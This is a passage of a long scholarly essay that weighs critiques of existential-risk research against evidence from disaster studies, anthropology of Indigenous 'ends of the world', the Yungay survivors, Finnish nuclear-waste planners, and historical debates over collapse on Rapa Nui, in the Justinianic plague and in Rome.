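They illustrate what a list of separate hazards can miss with a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The spraying might do little direct harm, but if a war or a solar storm stopped it for long enough, the warming it had offset would arrive very quickly. A list with separate rows for geoengineering and nuclear war would miss this danger, because it exists only when the two occur together.

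For the same reason, Cremer and Kemp would ask how much climate change raises the chance of extinction in a world with particular weaknesses. They think it is a mistake to ask whether it "is" an existential risk. They also tentatively suggest that researchers may concentrate on hazards because they believe nobody can stop a technology, so reducing people's exposure to it seems to have little point. Scientists were already concentrating on hazards during the Cold War.

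By 2024, the editors who reprinted the boring-apocalypses paper in an anthology called its approach "widely adopted". Beard and Torres (2024) trace the field's most recent phase partly to its contact with disaster studies. Much of the evidence for this shift comes from the Cambridge centre and people close to it, so it may not represent the whole field. Still, the evidence suggests that the charge fits the popular books of 2014 to 2021 better than it fits research today.

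### The UN's disaster office

In 2023 the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council published a briefing note on hazards with catastrophic or existential potential. They worked with the Cambridge centre and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank. According to Sundaram and Mani, the note called for a better understanding of extreme scenarios so that governments could prepare for failures that spread from one system to another.

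Sundaram and Mani's 2025 review, which they wrote to inform the note, describes a weakness in the rules as well as in the research. Governments and international bodies mostly manage global risks one hazard at a time, and have much less coherent arrangements for the vulnerabilities that turn a hazard into a catastrophe. The review also covers newer frameworks, including a 2025 one by Arnscheidt and co-authors that adds "latent risk", meaning dangers that become active only once the world has changed, for instance after another catastrophe.

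This work is good evidence of contact between the two fields, but existential-risk researchers did much of the writing, so it doesn't show that disaster researchers have gained much influence over them. The UN note also starts from hazards, as its title shows, even though the office behind it has long experience of vulnerability.

### How well does the charge hold up?

For some hazards, vulnerability hardly matters. Liu and colleagues give the example of a physics experiment that makes this part of space uninhabitable. No building code or welfare system would help, so the only useful policy would be to prevent the experiment.

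For most of the dangers on Ord's list, the harm would depend partly on how societies prepared and responded. Even after a super-eruption, the number of deaths would depend on how much food people had stored and whether they shared it. AI, which accounts for more than half of the total risk Ord estimates, may be the important exception. If a superintelligent system could defeat any defence, it would make sense to concentrate on the hazard. If AI is more likely to cause harm by disrupting economies or destabilising nuclear deterrence, the strength of institutions matters a great deal. People who disagree about hazard-centred analysis may therefore be disagreeing about what advanced AI could do.

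Vulnerability is also difficult to measure. Researchers can compare how many people died in similar floods in rich and poor countries, but they have no comparable record of global catastrophes. Lessons from smaller disasters may not apply to global ones. Wealth usually protects people from floods, yet rich, closely connected Europe lost billions of dollars to a modest Icelandic eruption. Researchers also risk identifying vulnerability only after a disaster, when they can use it to explain any outcome.

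Disaster researchers have made similar complaints. Faas (2016) reports criticism that vulnerability is hard to measure, and that frameworks based on it treat people as helpless and reinforce stereotypes about poor countries. But hazard-centred estimates have the same measurement problem. Anyone who estimates the chance that a nuclear war ends civilisation has to assume something about how well the survivors would cope, and usually doesn't state that assumption.

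Ord's "risk factors" account for some social conditions, and he gives great weight to one of them, war between great powers. In *The Precipice* he suggests that such war contributes more than one percentage point of existential risk this century, about three times as much as the first five rows of his table combined. Those rows include nuclear war, climate change and every natural hazard.

Cremer and Kemp reply that he still puts direct risks first, and that nobody understands society well enough to separate direct risks so neatly from risk factors. Their second point is persuasive, but it is also a problem for the more complex assessment they recommend, which requires more knowledge of how societies behave.

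*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020), by other researchers at the Oxford institute, goes further than Ord. It divides an extinction into three phases: a catastrophe begins, grows to a global scale, and reaches everyone. People can prevent it in the first phase, respond in the second, and rely on resilience in the third. This framework is more than a list of hazards, and it came out a year before Cremer and Kemp's critique.

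Disaster research has least to offer on the third phase. In nearly every disaster on record, people outside the affected area could send food, doctors and money, and later help rebuild. Researchers who study recovery usually observe places that had such help. After a global catastrophe, there might be nobody outside the affected area to provide it.

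## What do anthropologists say about the end of the world?

Some scholars argue that many Indigenous peoples of the Americas have already lived through the end of their world, and that writers who treat the end of the world as a future event overlook them. European conquest and the diseases that came with it killed around nine-tenths of these peoples, and governments later drove many of the survivors' descendants off their land. Disaster researchers mostly study places that could get help from outside, whereas in this case outsiders brought the disaster.

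Anthropologists share this argument with other disciplines. Its best-known advocates include the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro, the philosophers Déborah Danowski and Kyle Whyte, and Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury, who published their version in a journal of international relations. They all ask which people a catastrophe happens to, whereas Parfit and Bostrom began with humanity as a whole.

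### Living on after the end of a world

In *The Ends of the World* (English edition 2017), the Brazilian scholars Danowski and Viveiros de Castro compare stories about the end of the world from films, novels, philosophy and Amazonian myth. An excerpt, *Is There Any World to Come?* (2015), distinguishes a "world without us", in which humans have died out, from an "us without world", in which people outlive the world that supported them.

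The second category includes the technological "Singularity", a future that transhumanists hope for. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro put it there because it would free people from their bodies and from the Earth, as Peterson (2018) explains in *Humans and Terrans at the Ends of the World*, a review of the book. Bostrom's largest calculation counts minds that run on computers as most of what extinction would destroy, but for Danowski and Viveiros de Castro, people who had turned into such minds would already have lost their world.

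Many Amazonian myths begin with people who exist before the world does. Some of these first people turn into animals, plants, rivers and stars, and the rest become the humans of today. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro explain that Amazonian peoples therefore see other species as peoples with societies of their own. On this view, a community that loses its forest loses social relationships as well as food.

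Whyte, who is Potawatomi, describes such a loss in his own people's history. In the nineteenth century the United States forced some Potawatomi to move about 1,000 miles, from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains. Whyte (2019) points out in *Climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe* that they had to adjust quickly to a completely different ecosystem and climate.

*Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (Whyte, 2018) argues that many of the things other people fear most from climate change have already happened to Indigenous peoples, including collapsed ecosystems, economic ruin and forced relocation. Whyte writes that when colonisers cut a community off from a plant or animal that mattered to it, the loss was comparable to that species going extinct, though a global list of extinct species would not include it. He has often discussed this comparison with Preston Hardison,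 a policy analyst for the Tulalip Tribes. Whyte also says his ancestors would have seen the present as a dystopia because their descendants have so little control over their land and government.

Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, question existential-risk research directly, including writing on "human extinction" and "global catastrophic risks". They ask whose world people expect to end. Their subtitle contrasts "white apocalyptic visions" with the futures that Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour imagine. They argue, in part, that talk of a shared fate hides how much worse climate change will be in the Global South.

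The conquest of the Americas may meet one of the field's own definitions of a global catastrophe. Heather Davis and Zoe Todd, whom Whyte quotes, put the deaths at 50 million. The world had somewhat under 500 million people in 1500, so roughly one person in ten died, which is the usual threshold. But the deaths took place over more than a century, so the strictest definition would exclude them.

### The argument in steps

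The argument leads to two conclusions, one moral and one empirical:

1. A people's world is more than the planet it lives on. It includes the places, species, institutions and relationships that its way of life depends on.
2. Colonisers destroyed much of this for many Indigenous peoples, often within a few generations.
3. Those peoples therefore lost their worlds, even where their descendants survived.
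4. Such a loss is a grave harm whoever suffers it, so anyone who compares catastrophes should count it.
5. People who have come through such a loss know things about endurance that others don't, so anyone who studies survival should learn from them.

The fourth step is the moral claim and the fifth is the empirical one, and either could be true without the other. The Potawatomi removal would be a serious injustice even if nobody could learn anything from it about surviving a nuclear winter. An emergency planner could learn from how the Potawatomi adapted without taking a view on how their loss compares with extinction.

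### Is human extinction a different kind of loss?

Existential-risk researchers can reply that the argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "world". In *Indigenous worlds and planetary futures*, Szerszynski contrasts the "worlds" of Amerindian peoples with the world as a planet, which is four and a half billion years old and will probably last about another five billion. The Potawatomi lost a homeland, but Potawatomi people can still teach their history and rebuild their institutions. Human extinction would leave nobody to do this, and there would be no later generations. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro's own categories support the distinction, because the Potawatomi became an "us without world", while extinction would leave a "world without us".

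This is a good reason not to treat the destruction of one people's way of life as a small version of extinction. But Bostrom's 2002 definition also covers anything that would "drastically curtail" humanity's potential, and Whyte similarly describes his own people as having "dramatically curtailed collective agency". If a lost future counts as a catastrophe for humanity even when humans survive, it is hard to see why it should not count as one for a people when some of its members survive.

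Bostrom could answer that humanity's future contains vastly more lives. That would be a sound reason to give human extinction priority if the value of lives adds up, as his calculation assumes. It is less convincing if a language or a way of life has value of its own, because extra lives elsewhere would not replace it. Either way, Parfit's point about lost futures also applies, on a smaller scale, to a people that dies out, so Bostrom's answer can justify ranking human extinction first but not leaving out the other losses.

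Another disagreement is about which outcomes are catastrophes. According to the magazine Electra, Danowski and Viveiros de Castro consistently maintain that the end of the Western capitalist world is not the end of everything. On that view, if industrial society collapsed for good and people lived on in small farming and hunting communities, this need not be the end of humanity's prospects. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, however, it would be permanent stagnation, and so an existential catastrophe.

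### What can survivors teach other people?

Danowski and Viveiros de Castro call the Indigenous survivors of the conquest "veritable end-of-the-world experts". *Eduardo Viveiros de Castro*, a Verso essay on their work, quotes the phrase with approval. The description needs support from examples of what these survivors know.

Whyte describes how the Anishinaabe peoples, who include the Potawatomi, traditionally changed their form of government with the seasons. Authority passed between villages, bands, families and other groups as people adjusted to what the land provided. Someone designing institutions for a world with unreliable harvests could learn from this. But Whyte also explains that American settlers set out to end the seasonal system, so its history shows how conquerors can remove a society's ability to adapt.

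Indigenous writers don't claim that having survived once makes people safe. Whyte quotes the scholar Leanne Simpson, who says that Indigenous peoples have always been able to adapt but that their stories and culture can't keep up with the speed of present changes.

Two other problems limit what survivors' experience can show about a global catastrophe. First, only peoples with survivors can pass on what they learned. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro's excerpt opens with an eighteenth-century drawing of two masked Jurupixuna, an Amazonian people that no longer exists. The Jurupixuna may have tried the same things as their neighbours and died out anyway. Second, some survivors had somewhere to go, and a global catastrophe might leave no refuge. When the United States pushed Anishinaabe communities off their land, some found refuge with other Anishinaabe in Canada.

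Sympathetic reviewers have also criticised the idea of Indigenous people as experts on the apocalypse. Bacevic, in *Anthropocene dreams*, objects that the book *The Ends of the World* presents them as "last-minute saviours" with little life of their own, and that its references remain mostly European. Peterson doubts that it helps to divide people into "Humans", who caused the crisis, and "Terrans", who still belong to the Earth. These objections are serious because a researcher who expects wisdom from a people may not notice when they disagree or have no answer.

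Some stories of an earlier apocalypse are not straightforward memories of conquest. Urarina people in the Peruvian Amazon say that the sky fell long ago and that shamans stopped the destruction by drinking ayahuasca, a hallucinogenic brew. They expect the world to end again, and connect this with selfishness and worsening weather. These beliefs may come partly from colonial violence, but also from Christian missions and from daily life in a place where almost everything rots. A researcher has to spend a long time with the Urarina to tell these influences apart.

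In ethnography, anthropologists live or work alongside people, watch what they do and talk with them over months or years. This can reveal things that a modeller would not know to include, though it can't produce a probability of extinction.

### The survivors of Yungay

On 31 May 1970 an earthquake in Peru broke ice and rock off a mountain above the Andean town of Yungay. The avalanche buried the town, and about 300 of its roughly 4,500 people survived. The earthquake killed nearly 70,000 people in all.

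The anthropologist Anthony Oliver-Smith was about to begin research on markets in Yungay. He recalls in the Society for Applied Anthropology's *Interview with Anthony Oliver-Smith* that he would have been there during the disaster if family matters had not delayed him. He then studied the survivors instead, particularly why they refused to move to a new site at Tingua.

Oliver-Smith found that the survivors of Yungay had a sophisticated understanding of what they would lose by relocating. Their identity depended on being people of Yungay, and their leaders also thought the move would lower their social and economic standing. The survivors successfully resisted it. A planner who knew only how many people had survived and where the ground was safe might have thought them irrational.

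Class still divided the survivors, even after more than nine in ten of the town's people had died. Those from the town saw equal distribution of aid to all social groups as a threat to their own position. This is a problem for anyone planning emergency food for a global catastrophe, because calculations of how many people the supply could feed often assume that people will agree to share it.

Yungay also shows that a town can regain its buildings and population but lose much of its old way of life. Oliver-Smith told the Los Angeles Times (1998) that the survivors never found a good explanation for what had happened but did find a reason for living in "the survival of Yungay". By then the town had new customs and new leaders, and a generation had grown up with no memory of the old town.

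Oliver-Smith later called the 1970 earthquake "five hundred years of disaster" in the title of an article in *Desastres y Sociedad* (1994), a Latin American journal of disaster research. That dates the beginnings of the disaster to about the time of the Spanish conquest. In this respect his work is close to Whyte's, and to that of disaster researchers who look for the causes of vulnerability in the distant past.

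Yungay shows that people may refuse a sensible-looking plan for reasons that outsiders have not thought to ask about. But it was only one town, so we cannot infer from it how survivors would behave if every town had been destroyed.

### The experts who plan for the far future

Anthropologists can also study the people who try to prevent catastrophes. Vincent Ialenti spent 32 months among experts planning a permanent underground store for nuclear waste at Olkiluoto, an island in western Finland. He recorded 121 interviews with engineers, geologists, managers, critics and others, visited people at work and read their technical reports.

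The company in charge, Posiva, had to convince Finland's nuclear regulator that the waste would not harm people in the distant future. Its experts prepared a "safety case" made up of thousands of pages of evidence and computer models. In Long Now's *Deep time underground* (2024), Ialenti describes how they modelled the store over 250,000 years, long enough to include at least one future ice age. They accepted that their forecasts might be completely wrong, but thought several flawed scenarios were better than none.

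His fieldwork also helps explain what the experts' numbers meant. In one model, 6,000 people live around Olkiluoto and eat only local food. The experts knew that this cold, dark region could not feed so many. They chose to exaggerate people's exposure to radiation to show the regulator that the store would be safe even then. A reader who saw only the model might mistake this exaggeration for a forecast. The same could happen with any estimate of catastrophic risk that authors repeat without the reasons behind it.

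*Death and succession among Finland's nuclear waste experts* (Ialenti, 2017) describes how one expert's death disrupted the country's nuclear waste project. The expert, whom Ialenti calls Seppo, had led the work on the safety case since the 1980s. He was brilliant and bad-tempered, and he rarely wrote down the assumptions behind his methods. When he died in a bicycle accident in the mid-2000s, the work stopped temporarily. His colleagues spent months searching his computer and trying to interpret his notes in the margins of old drafts.

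Posiva had not prepared for the loss of one employee, even though it had been preparing for ice sheets and earthquakes tens of thousands of years away. It later gave Seppo's role to a team of fewer than ten specialists and asked for much more documentation and outside review. This made the project less dependent on any one person, but one of Seppo's former colleagues complained to Ialenti that experts now competed for attention and wasted money on frivolous research.

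Ialenti relied partly on colleagues' memories of Seppo, who had been dead for years, and he acknowledges that they told the stories selectively. Their judgements of him are therefore less reliable than the evidence that work stopped and that Posiva reorganised it. A modeller could include the death of a key expert in an assessment of the project, but would first have to discover that such a person existed. Existential-risk researchers have reason to ask whether their own field also depends on a few key people, since Jehn and colleagues found that a small group had written most of the work on feeding people after a catastrophe.

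## Do archaeologists and historians accept the stories of collapse?

Nobody has seen a global civilisation fall and rebuild, so existential-risk researchers have to study smaller disasters to judge whether survivors would recover. They often cite the great plagues and the fall of Rome, and popular writers add Easter Island. Historians and archaeologists disagree about how bad some of these disasters were, and many now doubt that the one on Easter Island happened at all. They also define "collapse" differently, as a rapid, lasting loss of political order, of population or of social complexity.

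### What Ord and MacAskill infer

In *Why we need worst-case thinking to prevent pandemics* (2020), an extract from *The Precipice*, Ord considers four pandemics: the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century, the Black Death, the diseases Europeans took to the Americas, and the 1918 influenza. He puts the death rate in the great bubonic plagues at 25% to 50% in the affected regions. Civilisation there faltered but recovered, and no whole continent collapsed. Ord takes this as a reason to think civilisation would probably survive a similar death rate worldwide.

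He also argues that civilisation could recover if it did fall. Civilisations have arisen independently at least seven times, and survivors would have advantages that the earlier founders lacked, such as domesticated crops and scrap metal from ruined cities. He still treats unrecoverable collapse as one of three main types of existential catastrophe, according to EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse*, an encyclopedia entry written for effective altruists.

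William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, is similarly optimistic in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). His main example of a collapse is the western Roman Empire. The city of Rome shrank from about a million people to some tens of thousands, and took until the twentieth century to grow back. MacAskill nonetheless thinks that humanity would probably rebuild even if a catastrophe killed 99% of people, which would leave about 80 million alive. He worries most about coal, because earlier generations have burned much of what was easy to dig up, which might make a second industrial revolution harder to start than the first.

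These arguments combine two claims. The first is that societies can lose a large part of their population without collapsing, and its main evidence is the plagues. The second is that societies that do collapse later recover, and its usual evidence is Rome.

A critic of Ord, writing in the series *Exaggerating the risks*, thinks the same history should reassure us even more. Ord describes surprisingly resilient societies but gives natural pandemics a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. The critic doubts that even 10,000 repeats of Covid-19 would cause one, and wants Ord to explain how a worse natural pandemic could.

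### Easter Island

The geographer Jared Diamond made Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, the best-known example of a society that destroyed itself. In *Collapse* (2005), he describes islanders who cut down their palm forest and so lost the wood for canoes, much of their soil and many wild foods. On his account, the population crashed in the 1600s amid famine, war and cannibalism. Diamond compares the island with the Earth because the islanders, like people on Earth, had nowhere to flee and nobody to ask for help.

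Supporters of this theory have put the peak population at about 15,000. European visitors in the 1700s estimated between 1,500 and 3,000, so the crash would have killed at least 80% of the islanders. But the visitors' estimates also fit a population that grew slowly and was never much larger.

A crash on that scale should show up in people's DNA. When few people survive, their descendants have more recent common ancestors, and particular genetic variants occur together more often than they would in a large population. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota et al., 2024) looked for this pattern in 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. They lived after the supposed crash but probably before the slave raids of the 1860s, which changed the population drastically.

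The team estimated that the population was smallest around the first settlement and then grew steadily. They also simulated the DNA that different population histories would produce. Simulations in which only 10% to 50% of people survived a second crash did not match the real genomes, and the best match had no second crash. The method is less able to rule out a smaller loss, such as a fifth of the population. It also measures "effective" population size, which reflects how many people contribute to later generations and is hard to convert into a head count.

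Archaeologists have tested the theory with radiocarbon dates, because larger populations usually leave more charcoal and rubbish. Lima and co-authors found population declines in 1430–1550 and 1640–1700 and linked them to drought and the loss of palms. In *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021), DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues object that converting radiocarbon ages into calendar years creates false peaks and dips, and that Lima's team probably mistook these for population changes.

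DiNapoli and his colleagues reanalysed 201 dates with four models, in which population growth was affected by forest cover, climate, both or neither. All four models fitted about equally well, and in each the population grew until Europeans arrived in 1722. The researchers acknowledge that there may be too few dates to tell the models apart. Their results are therefore good evidence against a large crash but cannot show that drought and deforestation did no harm.

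Researchers in this debate agree that the forest disappeared, through land clearance and the rats that settlers brought, but they disagree about how its loss affected people. DiNapoli and colleagues point out that islanders spread broken rock over their fields, which made the soil more productive, and that there is no evidence they relied much on palms for food. On this view, clearing the forest gave them more farmland. A 2024 survey of these rock gardens by Davis and co-authors found enough to help feed a few thousand people, but not 15,000.

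Valentí Rull, a palaeoecologist, has argued that severe droughts ended monument building and drove people inland. At least one crater lake seems to have dried out. But most of the radiocarbon dates come from coastal settlements and show no decline there, and the islanders seem to have drunk groundwater that came out along the shore.

The genetic evidence is particularly valuable because a separate team produced it using a different method. Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo, who helped write the radiocarbon paper, had been arguing against Diamond's account for years.

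Rapa Nui did suffer a catastrophe, but much later, in the 1860s. Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders, and smallpox then reduced the population to about 110. If 3,000 people lived there before the raids, the population fell by more than 96%. Moreno-Mayar told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that he personally sees the older theory as part of a "colonial narrative" about primitive people who could not manage their resources. The genomes can't show why the theory became popular, but they make the island a poor example of self-inflicted collapse and a better one of what raiders and new diseases can do to an isolated society.

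### The Plague of Justinian

Bubonic plague reached the Mediterranean in about 541 and kept returning until about 750. According to *Modeling the Justinianic Plague*, "maximalist" historians believe that it killed between a quarter and half of the people in the Eastern Roman Empire within a few years. Their estimates range from 15 to 100 million deaths, and many connect the plague with the end of the ancient world.

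In 2019 the historian Lee Mordechai and his colleagues challenged this view in *The Justinianic Plague*. They reasoned that a disaster on that scale should have left marks in many kinds of evidence, so they checked written sources, laws, coins, papyri, inscriptions, pollen, ancient DNA and graves. Princeton University's *Maybe the first plague wasn’t that bad, say researchers* (2019) describes some of the results. Pollen shows no fall in farming that would fit mass death. Burying the dead together did not become more common, although it did during the Black Death. Only two known inscriptions explicitly mention the plague.

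Mordechai's team accept that a plague killed people across Eurasia, but they object that earlier historians applied the most dramatic accounts to places that had left no such account. One ancient author claimed that the plague had killed 99.9% of the population, and another claimed that Justinian was a demon who killed a trillion people.

The Cambridge historian Peter Sarris replied in *New Approaches to the 'Plague of Justinian'* (2021). He objects to counting how often ancient texts mention plague, because authors wrote about different subjects. Procopius, for example, broke off from a military history to describe the plague in Constantinople. The University of Cambridge's account of the article also describes the legal evidence. In March 542 Justinian issued a law to support bankers amid what he called the "encircling presence of death". In 544 he tried to control wages, and complained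 that the plague had made workers greedy when it should have made them better people. The government also issued lighter gold coins for the first time since it had introduced the currency two centuries earlier.

Sarris's legal evidence is strong evidence of a labour shortage, because employers rarely have to compete for workers unless there are too few of them. It is weaker evidence of how many people died, because a labour shortage in and around the capital is compatible with either 10% or 50% mortality across the empire.

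Archaeologists have since confirmed how deadly an outbreak could be. At Jerash, in modern Jordan, people turned abandoned pottery workshops under the hippodrome into a mass grave. The geneticist Rays Jiang told Michigan Public (2026) that it filled with hundreds of bodies within days. Smithsonian Magazine's *Dead Bodies Filled a Mass Grave When the First Pandemic Struck* reports that the victims had a single strain of the plague bacterium and so probably died in one outbreak. Many were immigrants, whom the historian Nükhet Varlık describes in the same article as among the most vulnerable people in the city.

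The grave rules out a uniformly mild plague, but we can't infer the death rate across an empire from one terrible week in one city. Existential-risk researchers have sometimes made that kind of inference. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* repeats an estimate that the first wave killed 20% of the Byzantine population, or about 5.6 million people. That estimate applies a mortality rate calculated for Constantinople to the whole empire. Plague did reach some rural places, including a village in Cambridgeshire, but it may not have killed villagers at the same rate as people in a crowded capital.

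If Mordechai's team are right, Ord loses one of his two examples of a society that survived a death rate of 25% to 50%, because the plague never killed that large a share of the Eastern Roman Empire's population. The Black Death is still strong evidence that states can survive enormous losses, but it is one pandemic, and it struck societies in which most people grew food.

If the maximalists are right, Ord's example holds, but Sarris gives a reason to use it carefully. He argues that historians should not judge a pandemic's importance mainly by whether society collapsed. A state can survive and still lose territory, wealth or the ability to cope with the next crisis.

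### What ended with Rome?

Historians agree that the western Roman Empire ended, but they disagree about how much else ended with it. The last emperor in Italy lost power in 476, and by then several kingdoms had divided the empire's territory.

Bryan Ward-Perkins, in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), argued from everyday objects that living standards fell a long way. Under the empire, even poor households owned well-made pottery from distant workshops, and many farm buildings had tiled roofs. Both later became rare in much of the west, and in Britain potters stopped using the wheel. The historian Peter Brown had earlier emphasised continuity and invention in religion and culture. The new kings in the west employed Roman officials and issued laws in Latin, the Church grew stronger, and the eastern half of the empire lasted until 1453.

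Both descriptions can be accurate, since a farmer in Britain could lose his tiled roof in the same century that a bishop in Gaul gained power. Whether "Rome" recovered depends on what is being measured, because Latin literature hardly stopped but the city's population took well over a thousand years to return.

The favoured explanation of Rome's end has also changed with the times. Eisenberg (2024), a historian who worked with Mordechai on the plague, describes a long contest between "Germanist" explanations, which focus on the peoples who moved into the empire, and "Romanist" ones, which focus on Roman society. Explanations based on climate and disease used to be marginal, but they became far more common as people began to worry about global warming and, from the 1980s, about new epidemics. They may still be right, and scientists have much better evidence of ancient climates and diseases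 than they used to. But an existential-risk researcher who cites Rome as independent evidence that climate change can destroy a civilisation may be citing an interpretation that became popular partly because people were already worried about climate change.

The Classic Maya are a similar case. Between about 750 and 950, kings in the southern lowlands stopped putting up dated monuments, people left many of the great cities, and the region lost much of its population. The political order of the southern cities collapsed, but the Maya did not disappear. Other cities flourished in the north, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today.

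### Objections to the stories

The archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee edited *Questioning Collapse* (2010) largely as a reply to Diamond. Specialists examined each of his cases, with Hunt and Lipo writing the chapter on Rapa Nui. The editors argue that very few societies have ended completely, and that resilience is usually the better description. They also worry about how stories of vanished civilisations affect living descendants, who may find that visitors to their ancestors' monuments think they no longer exist. But some Indigenous writers describe the loss of their peoples' worlds as an apocalypse, and an account based only on resilience can leave out that loss.

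Guy Middleton, who studies the end of Bronze Age Greece, has made the most sustained criticism of how authors define collapse. In *Understanding Collapse* (2017), he argues that they often treat the fall of a government as the fall of a civilisation, and then as the death of a people. States and dynasties collapse much more often than populations do. Authors who don't specify which they mean can use evidence that a government fell, such as burned palaces, to claim that a whole civilisation or people did too.

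The surviving sources also make collapse easy to exaggerate. Rulers and their scribes produced most of the texts and monuments, and they had the most to lose when a state fell. Peasants who stopped paying taxes might have described the same events differently, but few left any record. When the inscriptions stop, archaeologists lose their evidence about the king, and they may have to excavate ordinary houses to find out whether life changed for anyone else.

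Authors also tend to choose dramatic cases. Suppose 100 societies went through severe droughts and five collapsed. Someone who wrote a book about only those five would have plenty of evidence that droughts bring down societies, even though the other 95 survived. To estimate the danger of a drought, a researcher needs all 100 cases.

Diamond answered the critics in a 2010 review of *Questioning Collapse* in *Nature*. He thought it absurd to call a society resilient if most of its people had vanished, or if it had gone without writing and government for centuries. This is a fair objection to using "resilience" too loosely, since a people can have surviving descendants even after a severe catastrophe. But it doesn't answer the criticism of his account of Rapa Nui, where the dispute is over whether the population fell at all.

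The critics are also less independent of one another than the number of publications suggests. In *Demystifying Collapse* (2020), the Byzantine historian John Haldon and his co-authors, who include Middleton and Mordechai, argue that the word "collapse" often just makes past events more dramatic and pushes the people involved into the background. They want scientists and historians to work together on how a society's institutions and beliefs, including its ideas about time, affected its response to a shock, and they don't conclude that comparison is useless.

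### Scholars who still look for patterns

Many archaeologists and historians do generalise about collapse. The most influential is the anthropologist Joseph Tainter. According to Roman's *Theories and Models*, Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. This definition avoids part of Middleton's complaint because it specifies what a society must lose and doesn't require anyone to die.

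Tainter explained such losses in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Societies solve problems by adding complexity, such as more officials, soldiers and irrigation works. The first additions usually achieve a lot, but later ones cost more and achieve less. Rome's early conquests brought in treasure, for example, but the empire then had long borders to defend and no rich neighbours left to conquer. Emperors paid for their armies by putting less silver in the coins, which contained hardly any by the 260s. When people get so little in return for their taxes, they may prefer a simpler society, and a shock that the state would once have survived may bring it down.

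The theory explains why similar shocks have such different effects. One weakness, which it shares with theories of vulnerability, is that complexity is hard to measure, and a historian who already knows that a state fell can usually find signs of declining returns.

Large databases reduce the temptation to pick convenient cases. Daniel Hoyer and co-authors (2024) studied more than 150 crises using Seshat, a databank of comparable facts about past societies. *All Crises Are Unhappy in Their Own Way* reports that the outcomes varied greatly. Some societies suffered civil war, epidemics and a fall in population, while others came through with reforms and little violence. Hoyer's group found no typical crisis, which supports the critics' doubts about drawing lessons from a few famous disasters. But the researchers still have to decide what counts as a crisis, and sources are thin for many societies.

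Luke Kemp built another dataset, the Mortality of States, which records how long states lasted and is included in Beard and Hobson's anthology. When Marten Scheffer, Kemp and others analysed it in 2023, they found that a state's risk of ending rose over its first two centuries and then levelled off. This suggests that states become more fragile with age, at least for a while. Yet a state can end through conquest or a change of dynasty, and most of its subjects may carry on much as before.

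Of these works, *Goliath's Curse* (2025) is the most relevant to existential risk, since its author, Kemp, also co-wrote the critique of the techno-utopian approach. He calls societies in which a few people dominate the rest "Goliaths". His explanation of collapse resembles Tainter's, but he attributes the diminishing returns to extraction. Elites compete for wealth, take more and more from everyone else, and leave society corrupt, divided and easily broken by a war or drought.

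He also tries to tell the story from the point of view of ordinary people. He thinks many of them were better off once an empire had gone, and he points out that skeletons from Europe after the fall of Rome are taller than those from before. This is useful evidence of the burden the empire had placed on its subjects, but it doesn't show that the fall was harmless. Survivors had more land each partly because others had died, and those who died young could not benefit.

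*The People's History of Collapse*, a sympathetic review, says Kemp confirms recurring patterns in the literature, that inequality makes societies fragile and democratic participation makes them more resilient. The first pattern is plausible, but cause is hard to separate from effect. Very unequal societies also tend to be large and rich in monuments, so archaeologists are more likely to notice when they fall, while a small, equal society that broke up might leave only a few post-holes to excavate.

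### From past recoveries to future ones

The encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum defines civilisational collapse as a drastic loss of population or complexity "across essentially the entire world". By that definition, it has never happened. The collapses of Rome, the Maya cities and Rapa Nui were regional, and researchers who use them as evidence have to assume that a global collapse would be a larger version of a regional one.

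Even without that problem, past recoveries would be limited evidence. Suppose ten regional civilisations collapsed and all ten recovered. If each had a one in four chance of never recovering, all ten would still recover about 6% of the time. The record can suggest that permanent failure is unlikely, but it cannot establish the very low probabilities that existential-risk researchers often discuss.

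The corrections from archaeologists and historians don't all shift the estimated chance that a shock leads to permanent collapse in the same direction, either. That chance is the probability that the shock causes a collapse multiplied by the probability that people then fail to recover. The table covers the two separately.

| If researchers accept that... | Chance that a shock causes collapse | Chance of failing to recover |
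|---|---|---|
| Rapa Nui had no crash in the 1600s | Lower for deforestation | No change |
| The Plague of Justinian killed far fewer than a quarter of people | Less certain for mass death, perhaps higher | No change |
| Much of Roman society continued | Lower | Less certain, because Rome is a weaker test of recovery |
| Authors have chosen dramatic cases | Lower | Unclear |

Suppose a researcher gives a severe shock a 20% chance of causing a global collapse, and a collapse a 5% chance of being permanent. The shock then has a 1% chance of causing a permanent collapse. If historians persuade her that societies are tougher than she thought, she might halve the first figure to 10%. But if they also persuade her that few of the past societies that "recovered" had really collapsed, she might raise the second to 15%. Accepting both corrections would then raise her estimate of the overall risk to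 1.5%.

The larger uncertainty is how closely the future will resemble the past. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the Cambridge centre, brought the two literatures together in "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk". The chapter appears in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), a collection on what past societies can teach a fragile modern one, which also includes chapters by Tainter and Kemp. Historians of Rome can describe how a region recovered without asking whether humanity could have come to an end, but existential-risk researchers need an answer to that question.

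Some modern conditions make recovery easier. Survivors would inherit better crops, millions of books and the knowledge that electricity and vaccines are possible.

Other conditions would make recovery harder today. Most people in the Roman Empire or medieval Europe worked on the land, so many could still feed themselves when the state failed. Now only about a quarter of the world's workers are in farming, and the most productive farms depend on fuel, fertiliser and spare parts from other countries. Kemp argues that people no longer have the skills to fall back on a simpler way of life. Earlier societies in crisis also had no nuclear weapons to use on one another. Ord is right that people have founded civilisations several times, but they did so over thousands of years in a fairly stable climate, which survivors of a nuclear war or extreme warming might not have.

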